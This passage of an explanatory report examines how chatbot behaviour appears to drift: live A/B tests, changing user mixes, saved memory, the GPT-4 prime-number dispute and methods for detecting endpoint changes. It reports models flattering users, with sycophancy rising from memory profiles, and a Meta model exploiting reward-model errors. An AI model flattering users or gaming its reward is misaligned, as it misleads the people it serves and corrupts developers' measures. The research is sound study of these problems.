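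Companies have a reasonable argument for this measure. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful, and Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that people who use Ash more also improve more on a depression questionnaire. But MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* associates long daily use of ChatGPT with worse outcomes, and *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of companion chatbots to slightly lower wellbeing later.

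All these findings are correlations. Lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often, and people who are recovering may be more willing to keep using a mental-health app. A better test would randomly assign people to a more or less engaging version and measure their wellbeing months later. The trials at Chai, Meta and Slingshot AI lasted from about twelve hours to a month and mainly measured use. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) notes that predicting long-term results from short-term ones is difficult even in ordinary experiments with people.

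### Why companies test on live users

Tests and staged releases keep mistakes from reaching every user at once. In a product with a million users, a fault found at the 5% stage affects 50,000 people. Microsoft stopped four of its 24 Copilot tests early, mostly because the first results were clearly worse.

Random assignment is also the best way to find out what caused a change. Both groups go through the same outages, holidays and news events, so none of these can explain a difference between them. Any of them could skew a comparison of this month with last month. Ash's overall next-day return rate rose by 13.7% during the eight rounds, almost exactly the total that Zhu and colleagues had estimated. They don't treat this as confirmation, because the rest of the app was changing too.

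Live tests can reveal problems that offline tests miss or leave in doubt. In offline tests of Meta's twelfth version, a reward model rated the new answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testing. In the A/B test, active users used the new version 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues concluded that it had learned to exploit the reward model's errors, and they now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two sets of prompts, as a warning. Microsoft compared its offline benchmarks with the live results of 20 Copilot candidates and found no statistically significant link in the main comparisons, but with so few candidates, only a strong link would have shown up.

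The same method could reveal accumulated losses. If the provider in the ten-release example kept a small random group on the original version, a final comparison would easily detect the 5-point loss. But the provider would have to keep running the old version for months, and the people in that group would miss every improvement.

### How many tests are there?

Microsoft's 24 candidates were all for one feature of one product. Meta made eight releases but must have run more tests than that, because it tests every model update and every promising change to its training method. Nie and colleagues give no total. OpenAI's Paul Ellwood mentions "hundreds of experiments across hundreds of millions of users" in a testimonial on the website of Statsig, which makes A/B testing software. OpenAI then agreed to buy Statsig. The company's software had already "played a central role" in OpenAI's releases,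 according to OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025).

These statements don't show how many of the experiments changed the model's answers and how many changed only a button or a sign-up page. They also don't include how many ran at once, how long they lasted or what share of users took part. If a researcher gets different answers from the same ChatGPT account a month apart, OpenAI may have changed the product for everyone or only moved that account into a different test group.

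## Can a model seem to drift because its users or their questions have changed?

A model's average behaviour depends on what people ask it. If more people start asking for personal advice, its answers can become more flattering on average even though it answers each question as it did before. A company that monitors live conversations can mistake this for drift, and so can someone who judges a chatbot by the answers other people post online.

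### Splitting the change in two

To separate the two causes, an analyst sorts questions into kinds, such as personal advice and coding. For each kind, *D*<sub>0</sub> is its share of all questions in the earlier period and *D*<sub>1</sub> its share in the later one. The rate at which the model shows some behaviour on that kind of question is *b*<sub>0</sub> in the earlier period and *b*<sub>1</sub> in the later one. The average rate is then the sum of *D*<sub>0</sub>*b*<sub>0</sub> over all kinds before, and the sum of *D*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> after. Adding and subtracting the sum of *D*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>0</sub> splits the difference into two parts:

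$$\sum D_1 b_1 - \sum D_0 b_0 = \underbrace{\sum (D_1 - D_0)\, b_0}_{\text{new mix of questions}} + \underbrace{\sum D_1 (b_1 - b_0)}_{\text{new answers to the same questions}}$$

A model's average behaviour can change because users ask a different mix of questions or because the model answers the same kinds of question differently. Only the second can be drift. Suppose flattery appears in 20% of advice answers and 5% of coding answers, and advice grows from 10% to 30% of use, with coding making up the rest. The average rate of flattery rises from 6.5% to 9.5% because the mix has changed, even though the model hasn't.

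The two parts can also cancel each other out. If the developer retrains the model in the meantime and halves the flattery in advice answers to 10%, the average stays at 6.5%, and someone watching only the average would conclude that nothing had changed.

When both the mix and the answers change, the amount attributed to each depends on the order of the calculation. The formula above attributes +3 points to the mix and −3 to the answers. Weighting the change in answers by the old shares instead gives +1 and −1. Both versions are valid, so two analysts with the same data could disagree about how much the model improved.

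The split also depends on how finely the analyst sorts the questions. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and had a language model pick out those in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations. If that share doubled and the other topics kept their relative proportions, the overall rate would rise from 9% to about 11%. An analyst who treated all personal guidance as one kind of question would wrongly attribute that rise to a change in the model.

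The way people ask can matter too. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back against its assessment, and in 9% of the others. Anthropic gives this as one reason why Claude is more sycophantic when giving relationship advice, since users push back in 21% of those conversations and in 15% elsewhere. But if pushback adds 9 percentage points in every topic, the extra pushback explains only about half a point of the roughly 18-point gap between relationships and other topics. Most of the gap must have another cause, possibly that Claude hears only one side of the story.

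These rates suggest that a change in the mix of conversations would have a modest effect on how often Claude flatters users overall. Personal guidance makes up about 6% of conversations. Even if that share doubled and no other conversations contained flattery, the overall rate would rise by only half a percentage point.

### How use has shifted

The mix of questions has changed a lot. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the largest published study of ChatGPT, used language models to sort about 1.1 million conversations from personal accounts, so no researcher had to read them.

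| Share of ChatGPT messages | Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to paid work | 53% | 73% |
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | 7% |

Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the trend away from work continued until at least December 2025, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports no break in the following quarter. The users have also changed. More than a billion people now use ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that in France and Czechia the share of messages from people aged 35 or older rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year. Over half of active users write mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

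Most of the move away from work came from people changing their own habits rather than from the arrival of these newcomers. Chatterji and colleagues grouped users by when they signed up and followed each group over time. Later groups did use ChatGPT less for work, but the share of non-work messages also rose within every group, and the share among the earliest users stayed close to the share among all users.

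Some of the change also reflects people moving to other products. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the figures exclude company accounts and the programming tool Codex. Chatterji and colleagues suspect that technical help shrank partly because programmers had switched to such tools. If they are right, the average conversation in the ChatGPT app changed partly because a group of demanding users left the app.

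The mix of conversations people have with Claude can change within months. The March edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) compared a week in February 2026 with one in November 2025. Personal use of the Claude app grew from 35% to 42% of conversations, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Anthropic attributes this partly to students' winter holidays and partly to an influx of casual users. The role of new users is clearer here than at ChatGPT, since personal conversations made up 44% of the newest users' total, compared with 38% for people who had joined a year earlier.

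Questions also vary by day of the week. According to the June edition, also by Anthropic (2026), personal use rises from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people ask more about emotional problems, medicine and investments. At the flattery rates in the invented example, 20% for personal questions and 5% for the rest, the average would rise by about 2 percentage points every Saturday and fall again on Monday. So a company comparing a few days of traffic before and after an update needs to use the same days of the week.

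Ratings depend just as much on the mix of messages. Chatterji and colleagues divided messages into asking (for information or advice), doing (having the model produce something) and expressing. Asking was growing faster than doing, and users rated the answers to asking messages more highly. ChatGPT's average rating could therefore have risen during that year even if the model had not improved.

In its May 2025 account of the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much even a year before. Chatterji and colleagues put only 1.9% of messages under relationships and personal reflection, which is compatible with OpenAI's account because that category excludes advice on health and self-care and because total use grew. ChatGPT handled 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2.6 billion a year later, so even a constant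 share of 1.9% would mean an increase from about 9 million personal messages a day to 50 million.

Growth can also make people hear more about bad answers. If 1% of answers are bad in both years, bad answers rise from 4.5 million to 26 million a day, and more people will probably post about them. Someone reading a forum would see many more complaints even though the model was no worse than before.

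Changes in other users or their questions cannot explain why one person gets worse answers to the questions they have always asked. Other people's questions do not enter that person's conversation, and affect it only through tiny rounding differences when requests share a batch. The cause must be the served system, chance, or something that person now does differently. Such changes in the user population can still mislead people who judge the model by averages or by other people's complaints.

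### When new users change the model

A change in the mix of users can, however, cause real drift later if the developer trains the model on users' reactions. Suppose people who want advice prefer a flattering answer to a candid one 70% of the time, and programmers do so 45% of the time. If advice makes up 10% of the ratings and programming the rest, raters prefer the flattering answer in 47.5% of all comparisons, and a reward model that learns one general preference will score candid answers slightly higher. If advice makes up 30%, the figure rises to 52.5%, and the reward model will score flattering answers higher. The next version of the model would flatter programmers more, although their preferences and questions had stayed the same.

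A reward model also takes the question as input, so it can learn separate preferences for separate subjects. In that case only the advice would change, much as the model that Williams and colleagues trained learned to encourage just the 2% of users who rewarded it. Real training probably falls between these cases. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o added ratings as a reward while use was becoming more personal, which fits the first pattern, but OpenAI has published no evidence showing whether the new mix of users contributed.

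A developer can also respond to a new kind of use by training its models to handle it better. After finding the high rate of sycophancy in relationship advice, Anthropic wrote artificial conversations in which users criticize Claude's first assessment or give it a lot of one-sided detail, and used them to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It then tested the new models on the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships and also improved on other topics, which fits the idea that a preference learned on one subject spreads to others. Anthropic cautions that much else changed between the two models, so it can't say how much the new training data contributed. The test may also overstate the improvement, because it used conversations in which earlier models had already failed.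 The improvement isn't drift, since these were new models with new names, but a company could make the same change in an unannounced update.

### Saved memory

The input a model receives from one user can change a great deal even if the user's questions stay the same, because many apps add saved details about the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects flattery. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask a language model, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers also used a language model to condense each student's conversations into a memory profile.

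They then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the forum had decided that the poster had behaved badly. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user had done something wrong. Another language model judged the answers, and it agreed with the majority of three human raters on 81.5% of a sample.

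| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the student's conversations (points) | Change with a memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The effects for Gemini and Claude are far larger than any plausible change in the mix of questions could produce. Oddly, a short profile affected both models more than the full conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instructions mattered more than the information. They supplied the profile with a prompt that told the model to personalize its answer, but supplied the plain conversations without one. How well a model understood the student's personality made no significant difference.

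Some models also flattered more when the added text had nothing to do with the student. When the researchers filled the context with unrelated conversations on factual topics and writing tasks, sycophancy rose by 15 points for Llama, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini. A longer input alone can therefore make a model more sycophantic. The figure for Llama is less reliable because the model produced gibberish with more than half of these contexts, and the researchers had to exclude those.

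What a model has inferred about the user does seem to affect a second kind of sycophancy that Jain and colleagues studied, in which the model explains political issues from the user's point of view. Students rated how closely explanations from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini matched their politics, on a scale from 1 to 4. Adding the students' conversations made no significant difference to the ratings on average. But when the model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, the explanations were rated a quarter to half a point closer than when it had inferred nothing.

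It isn't clear how far these results apply to commercial apps. Providers do not offer their own memory features through the API, so the researchers built a simple one, and a better system might pass on only the details relevant to the question. GPT-5.1, the newest model in the test, showed no significant effect, and OpenAI had found no evidence of a broad effect in GPT-4o either. The study also compared only responses with two weeks of history and responses with none. Jain and colleagues expect more mirroring over longer periods, but they did not measure whether flattery grows with the memory.

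A growing memory changes only the model's input, so it isn't drift. It is drift if a provider switches memory on for everyone or rewrites the instruction that tells the model how to use it, and the table suggests that the effect could be large. Users would find it hard to tell the two cases apart. An easy check is to ask the same question several times with memory switched off, since a single answer may differ by chance.

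### Harder tasks and higher expectations

People also give a model harder tasks and longer projects as they get used to it. Suppose a model succeeds at 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. If 10% of a programmer's tasks are hard at first, the model succeeds 90.5% of the time. If that share grows to 40%, the success rate falls to 77%. This is the first part of the formula applied to one person. Longer projects have the same effect. OpenAI traced some of the complaints about Codex to sessions that had grown longer.

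OpenAI's figures show that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day than at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure was almost bound to rise, because it counts every kind of task a person has ever tried. Sending more messages means seeing bad answers more often, even if the error rate stays the same. Someone who sends 10 messages a day, 2% of which get a bad answer, sees one bad answer about every five days. At 15 messages a day, they see one every three or four days.

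Experienced users seem to fare better, at least with Claude. Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier brought more demanding tasks, but their conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The gap was about 3 points when comparing only conversations about the same narrow task, and about 4 after also accounting for the model, the country and the type of use. People may learn to write better prompts. The result is limited as evidence about users who feel that a model has declined, because Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded and the data exclude people who became disappointed and left. But it does count against the idea that long-term users as a group fail more because they attempt harder tasks.

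The simplest explanation is that the answers stay the same and people become harder to please. When complaints about GPT-4 spread in the summer of 2023, Willison (2023) thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and people were noticing its flaws. He considered the lack of release notes a bigger problem, because developers can't build dependable software on a service that changes without documentation.

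Rising expectations are a plausible explanation, but none of these studies measured them. They shouldn't be the default explanation, because they could account for any complaint, including the ones about Claude in 2025 and 2026 that turned out to be right. Users can test the explanation by asking an old question again. If only their expectations have changed, the new answer should be as good as the one saved in their chat history.

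### The prime number dispute

The GPT-4 debate of 2023 also produced the best-known example of a test whose choice of questions determined its result. In the first version of their paper, Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told it to think step by step. The March version answered 97.6% correctly and the June version 2.4%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 could no longer do mathematics.

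All 500 numbers were prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) repeated the test with 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. The March version classified almost all of them as prime, and the June version classified almost all of them as composite. Neither had done the calculation. In one answer from the original data, the March version correctly listed every divisor it needed to try, then answered that the number was prime without trying any of them. Only the model's default answer had changed. GPT-3.5's default answer had changed in the opposite direction, so it appeared to have improved enormously.

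Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers to the test, and *Analyzing ChatGPT’s Behavior Shifts Over Time* reports that GPT-4's accuracy on the revised version fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. If half of the numbers were prime, and GPT-4 did as well on the primes each month as in the original test, it must have recognized about 70% of the composites in March and nearly 100% in June. With these rates, one can calculate what GPT-4's accuracy would have been on other mixes of numbers.

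| Numbers in the test | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Only primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Half primes, half composites | 84% | 51% |
| Picked at random from 1,000 to 20,000 (11% prime) | about 73% | about 89% |

On randomly chosen numbers, the June version would have looked better than the March one. This would not have shown that it was better at identifying primes, because always answering "composite" is right for 89% of such numbers. Depending on the questions used, a test of the same two models can show a collapse, a decline or an improvement.

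The March version scored 84% on the revised test, which was balanced between primes and composites. It would have scored 50% by calling every number prime, so it could tell many composites from primes. This seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who concluded that all the versions were equally bad. The results may differ because the tests used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every composite with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. About 95% of the composites in this range have such a factor. If the revised test included them, the March version could have identified many of them while failing on composites with only larger factors.

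Part of the original claim still holds. Given the same prompt, the June version was worse at telling primes from composites. Chen, Zaharia and Zou think this is partly because it was less likely to reason step by step when told to, which they see as part of a wider decline in following instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor saw it skip the reasoning too and just reply yes or no. Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4 had become less likely to answer sensitive questions and opinion surveys, but better at questions that require combining several facts.

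The fall in code that ran without editing has a similar explanation. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the June version added non-code text around the code. The test checked only whether the whole answer would run, so answers with this text failed even if the code was correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a general distinction from this between a model's ability, which is what it can do with a suitable prompt, and its behaviour, which is what it does with a particular one. They argue that abilities come mainly from the long and expensive first stage of training, which developers don't repeat for a given model, while the cheaper later stages change behaviour all the time. A model can therefore stop showing an ability it still has. This is a reasonable default assumption, though hard to confirm in any single case. To show that an ability has gone, a tester would have to rule out every prompt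 that might bring it back.

For many users the distinction makes little difference. A program that runs the model's answer directly as code stops working when the answer contains an extra sentence, however good the code is. Someone who has spent weeks finding prompts that work has to start again. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point and offer it as a possible explanation of the complaints, alongside the theory that people notice more of a model's limitations as they use it more.

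The study compared two separately named snapshots, so it could not show that GPT-4 had changed without notice, or whether the change was gradual or sudden. It also did not address the popular suspicion that OpenAI had made the model worse on purpose to save money. OpenAI denied this, and Zaharia confirmed that he and his co-authors were not suggesting it.

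## How can outsiders detect a change, and how often do they find one?

Outsiders can check a model for drift by rerunning the same benchmark and comparing the scores. A balanced set of numbers would have prevented the worst misreading of the GPT-4 test. But scores on even a well-chosen benchmark vary by chance, so confirming a small decline takes a large number of questions.

Suppose a model's success rate falls from *p*<sub>1</sub> = 70% to *p*<sub>2</sub> = 67%. To detect this four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs

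$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 3{,}750$$

independent questions before the change and as many again after it. The difference enters the formula as a square, so a fall of 1.5 points would take about 15,000. Asking the same questions both times can reduce the 3,750 to almost 900, as in the example of Claude Code's length limit, because a question with the same result twice adds no noise.

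### What daily trackers have shown

Few outsiders can afford to ask that many questions every day. DailyBench, an early public tracker, ran a set of standard tests on five models four times a day. Chauvin and colleagues report that it stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

A later tracker focuses on one product, Claude Code. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that the company MarginLab built it in response to Anthropic's account of the three faults of August 2025. The tracker tests Claude Code on software tasks as programmers use it, so its scores reflect the whole served system as well as the Claude Code program.

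The tracker runs about 50 tasks a day. If Claude Code normally solves 70% of such tasks, chance alone moves the daily score by up to 13 points in either direction on 19 days out of 20, and the weekly score by up to 5 points. Collecting 3,750 results would take 75 days on each side of a change, and by then Anthropic would probably have changed something else.

In late January 2026, while programmers were discussing an apparent decline in the tracker's scores, a member of the Claude Code team said that a fault had entered the program on 26 January and that Anthropic had removed it two days later. The tracker runs only 100 tasks in two days, and chance alone can explain swings of 9 points in a sample that small. The scores alone therefore could not have established such a brief fault unless it was severe. A daily tracker of this size can detect serious failures, but it provides little evidence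 of slow declines.

Asking a single question a few times is an even weaker test. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) simulated tests that repeat one prompt and count the brands the model recommends. Five runs detected even a large difference only 15–19% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time took 15 to 25 runs. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells such audits, and he had to correct an earlier version that mistakenly used synthetic data. But the new figures are consistent with what the formula above predicts for so few answers.

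Benchmarks are poor at detecting small changes, partly because they reduce each answer to right or wrong. Tests that compare the text itself, or its token probabilities, can use much more of what the model returns.

### Comparing samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test of whether two endpoints produce the same distribution of text. Each endpoint continues 25 short passages from Wikipedia, an average of ten times per passage. For every pair of continuations of the same passage, the test counts the positions at which they match. If the endpoints behave identically, continuations from different endpoints should match as closely as continuations from the same endpoint.

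The test combines these comparisons into a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD} = \text{similarity within A} + \text{similarity within B} - 2 \times \text{similarity between A and B}$$

Suppose every answer is a single word, and endpoint A answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, while B gives each answer half the time. Two answers from A match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while two from B, or one from each, match 50% of the time. The distance is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. It would be zero if B gave the two answers at the same rates as A.

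The distance between two small samples is rarely exactly zero, even when both come from the same model, so Gao and colleagues drew many pairs of samples from the reference model to see how large the distance gets by chance. They then tried the test on five open models that they had quantized or watermarked (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text). At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected these changes 77.4% of the time in the median case. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

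The test could also detect further training. After 42 training steps on programming examples, a Llama model's continuations of Wikipedia passages had changed enough for the test to detect the difference more than half of the time. A change in the weights tends to affect answers on every subject, so a tester doesn't have to guess which ability has changed.

### Tracking the log probabilities of one token

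Chauvin and colleagues took this idea to its extreme. They send an endpoint the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, together with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. These values fluctuate slightly with the load on the server, so the method compares averages. If *ā<sub>i</sub>* is the average log probability of token *i* over several requests, and *n* tokens appear in the results, the test statistic is

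$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{\text{ before}} - \bar a_i^{\text{ after}}\right|$$

In the business plan example, a change lowered the logit of "risky" from 0 to −1. The log probabilities then change as follows:

| Next token | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| promising | −0.41 | −0.35 | 0.06 |
| sound | −1.41 | −1.35 | 0.06 |
| risky | −2.41 | −3.35 | 0.94 |

The average difference, *S*, is 0.35. Someone who sees only the chosen words needs about 300 answers from each period to detect this change, while someone who sees the log probabilities needs only a handful, provided those probabilities normally fluctuate by no more than a few hundredths.

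A permutation test shows whether *S* is larger than chance would produce. Suppose the tester has ten results from before and ten from after. A program shuffles all twenty, splits them into two groups of ten and recalculates *S*, many times. If nothing has changed, the real grouping is equivalent to a random one. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled groupings give an *S* at least as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the endpoint has changed. The test needs no assumption about the pattern of the fluctuations.

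To compare detection methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models with up to 8 billion weights. They made some versions by training the model a little further, and others by removing weights or adding random noise. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that a changed model gives a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

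| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Samples of text (Gao and colleagues' test) | 0.670 | $146 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |

The costs assume that the tester sends each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1 prices. A full comparison uses ten results from each period, so collecting the results after a change would take about ten hours. Log probability tracking is about a thousand times cheaper than the alternatives and can detect a single step of further training.

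But most endpoints don't return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues received them from 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. Access can also become more expensive. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter.

### Using prompts on which two tokens tie

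*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that achieves similar sensitivity from the output tokens alone. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely to come next.

When only two tokens are possible and the first one's logit is higher by *d*, its probability at temperature *T* is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

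The table shows how this probability responds when a tiny change in the model raises *d* by 0.01.

| Temperature | Tokens tied at first | First token already ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | 99.995% → 99.996% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% |

Prompts where two next tokens are almost equally likely make answers hard to repeat, but they are very sensitive tests for a change in the model. At a low temperature, such a prompt gives a mixture of the two tokens before the change and nearly always the same one afterwards. A prompt with one clearly most likely token gives that token both times, so it doesn't help detect the change.

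Exact ties between logits are common because chips round logits to a limited set of values. Without rounding, they would almost never occur. Small fluctuations in the calculation can also change which logit is higher from one request to the next when two are nearly tied.

To find such prompts, the tester sends many short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one first token. The tester then picks five of them, records 50 answers to each as a reference, and later checks each with three new requests. If a prompt is still evenly tied, its three answers will all agree a quarter of the time. This will happen for all five prompts at once in only about one check in a thousand, which is why the method uses several prompts.

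In tests on nine altered open models with up to 9 billion weights, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best alternative that also uses only text reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT costs more than log probability tracking but works on many more endpoints. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues used 2,000 candidate prompts and found at least one near-tie on 76% of 131 commercial endpoints without paying for extra reasoning.

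The method has two practical drawbacks. A prompt that produces a tie in one model is no more likely than any other prompt to produce one in a different model, so the tester has to search for new prompts for each model, and possibly after each change. Models that reason before answering are also harder to test because the provider may hide the first tokens, which ruled out two endpoints on Amazon Bedrock.

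### How often do endpoints change?

Chauvin and colleagues tracked the log probabilities of 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. In the table, one endpoint-year means one endpoint monitored for a year, or two for six months each.

| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year |
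|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 | 0.8 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 | 0.9 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 | 1.9 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 189 | 42.8 | 37 | 0.86 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The published weights are fixed, but the companies that host them can change the rest of the served system or replace the model. The other three changes affected closed models at xAI and Azure. Together, xAI, Azure and OpenAI averaged about one change per endpoint every four years, while the other providers averaged slightly more than one per endpoint per year.

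OpenAI's endpoints showed no changes. At the average rate, they would have had about six, and chance alone would rarely produce none, so OpenAI's API seems to have been unusually steady. One of the changes at Azure was to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, so a developer's model can be stable with one provider and change with another. The API's steadiness doesn't extend to ChatGPT, where OpenAI introduced GPT-5 during those months.

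The count depends heavily on where Chauvin and colleagues set their threshold. They compared each 24-hour period with the next and reported a change only if *S* rose above 1.0 and far exceeded the endpoint's usual fluctuations. The shift in the business plan example, with an *S* of 0.35, would not have counted, so the true number of small changes is probably higher. But nobody confirmed the 37 reported changes, and two of them appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint of the same model. One change at Chutes may have been superficial, because the tokens had new labels but the same probabilities.

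Chauvin and colleagues asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The near-tie method gave a higher rate in a shorter study. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint-year, but with only eight cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one to five. They chose cheap endpoints, which may change more often than others. They also counted a change only if it followed at least four stable days and lasted at least four more, which excluded changes at the very beginning or end of the study.

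Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the eight changes. On 29 January 2026, the provider began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many weights. A customer who didn't read the changelog would have kept using the old name and received answers from the new model. Two other detected changes, in a DeepSeek model at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, may reflect a similar replacement, since Together AI had redirected requests for the same model to a newer version on 23 January.

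Monitoring an endpoint continuously also leads to repeated false alarms. A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, run every hour, would raise about 438 a year. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, avoid this by adding up the evidence from successive checks and raising an alarm only when the total passes a threshold. Each check sends 800 short requests and converts the answers into lists of numbers to compare their meaning as well as their wording.

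They tested this system on a model they ran themselves, changing the model, its version, the serving software or the numerical format. It detected each of these changes at the next hourly check. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

In December 2025 the system also reported a change at the provider Parasail. This alarm is one of the few that a provider has explained: Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved to another hardware supplier.

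### The same model from different providers

An endpoint can differ from the original model without ever changing. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine providers, each endpoint supposedly serving one of four Llama models. They compared each endpoint's text with output from Meta's published weights, run in both 32-bit and 16-bit formats, and counted an endpoint as different only if it matched neither. They also lowered the risk of a false alarm to 1% and repeated each test on ten samples.

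Eleven endpoints differed: all four from Perplexity, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. All 13 endpoints from Anyscale, Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. Liang co-founded Together AI, but he and his co-authors did not share the research with any provider before publishing it.

Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its answers were also less varied. Three samples that continued a reference to a book of interviews all gave the same publisher and year, whereas the samples from Meta's weights did not. A lower temperature than the testers requested could cause this, though they couldn't see Perplexity's settings.

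The test can also miss differences. Only two providers disclosed an optimization likely to affect the output. One of them, Together AI, disclosed quantization, yet all its endpoints passed. It may have quantized only models that weren't tested, or quantized the tested ones too carefully for the test to detect.

Later studies suggest that providers still differed. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number, a favourite colour or the result of a coin toss, in four languages. Models are poor at choosing randomly, and each tends to repeat certain answers, which helps identify it. The survey used 326,047 responses and cost $34.44. In 10 of 34 cases where two providers served the same model, their answers differed as much as those of two different models. The method's error rate is about 7%, which could explain two or three of these cases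 but is unlikely to explain all ten.

Leshin and colleagues monitored the model Kimi K2 at several providers in November 2025. The endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot, didn't change, while nearly every check at DeepInfra set off an alarm. Such an endpoint may never stabilize, for example because the provider spreads requests over machines that behave differently. In that case, it makes little sense to ask which day the model changed.

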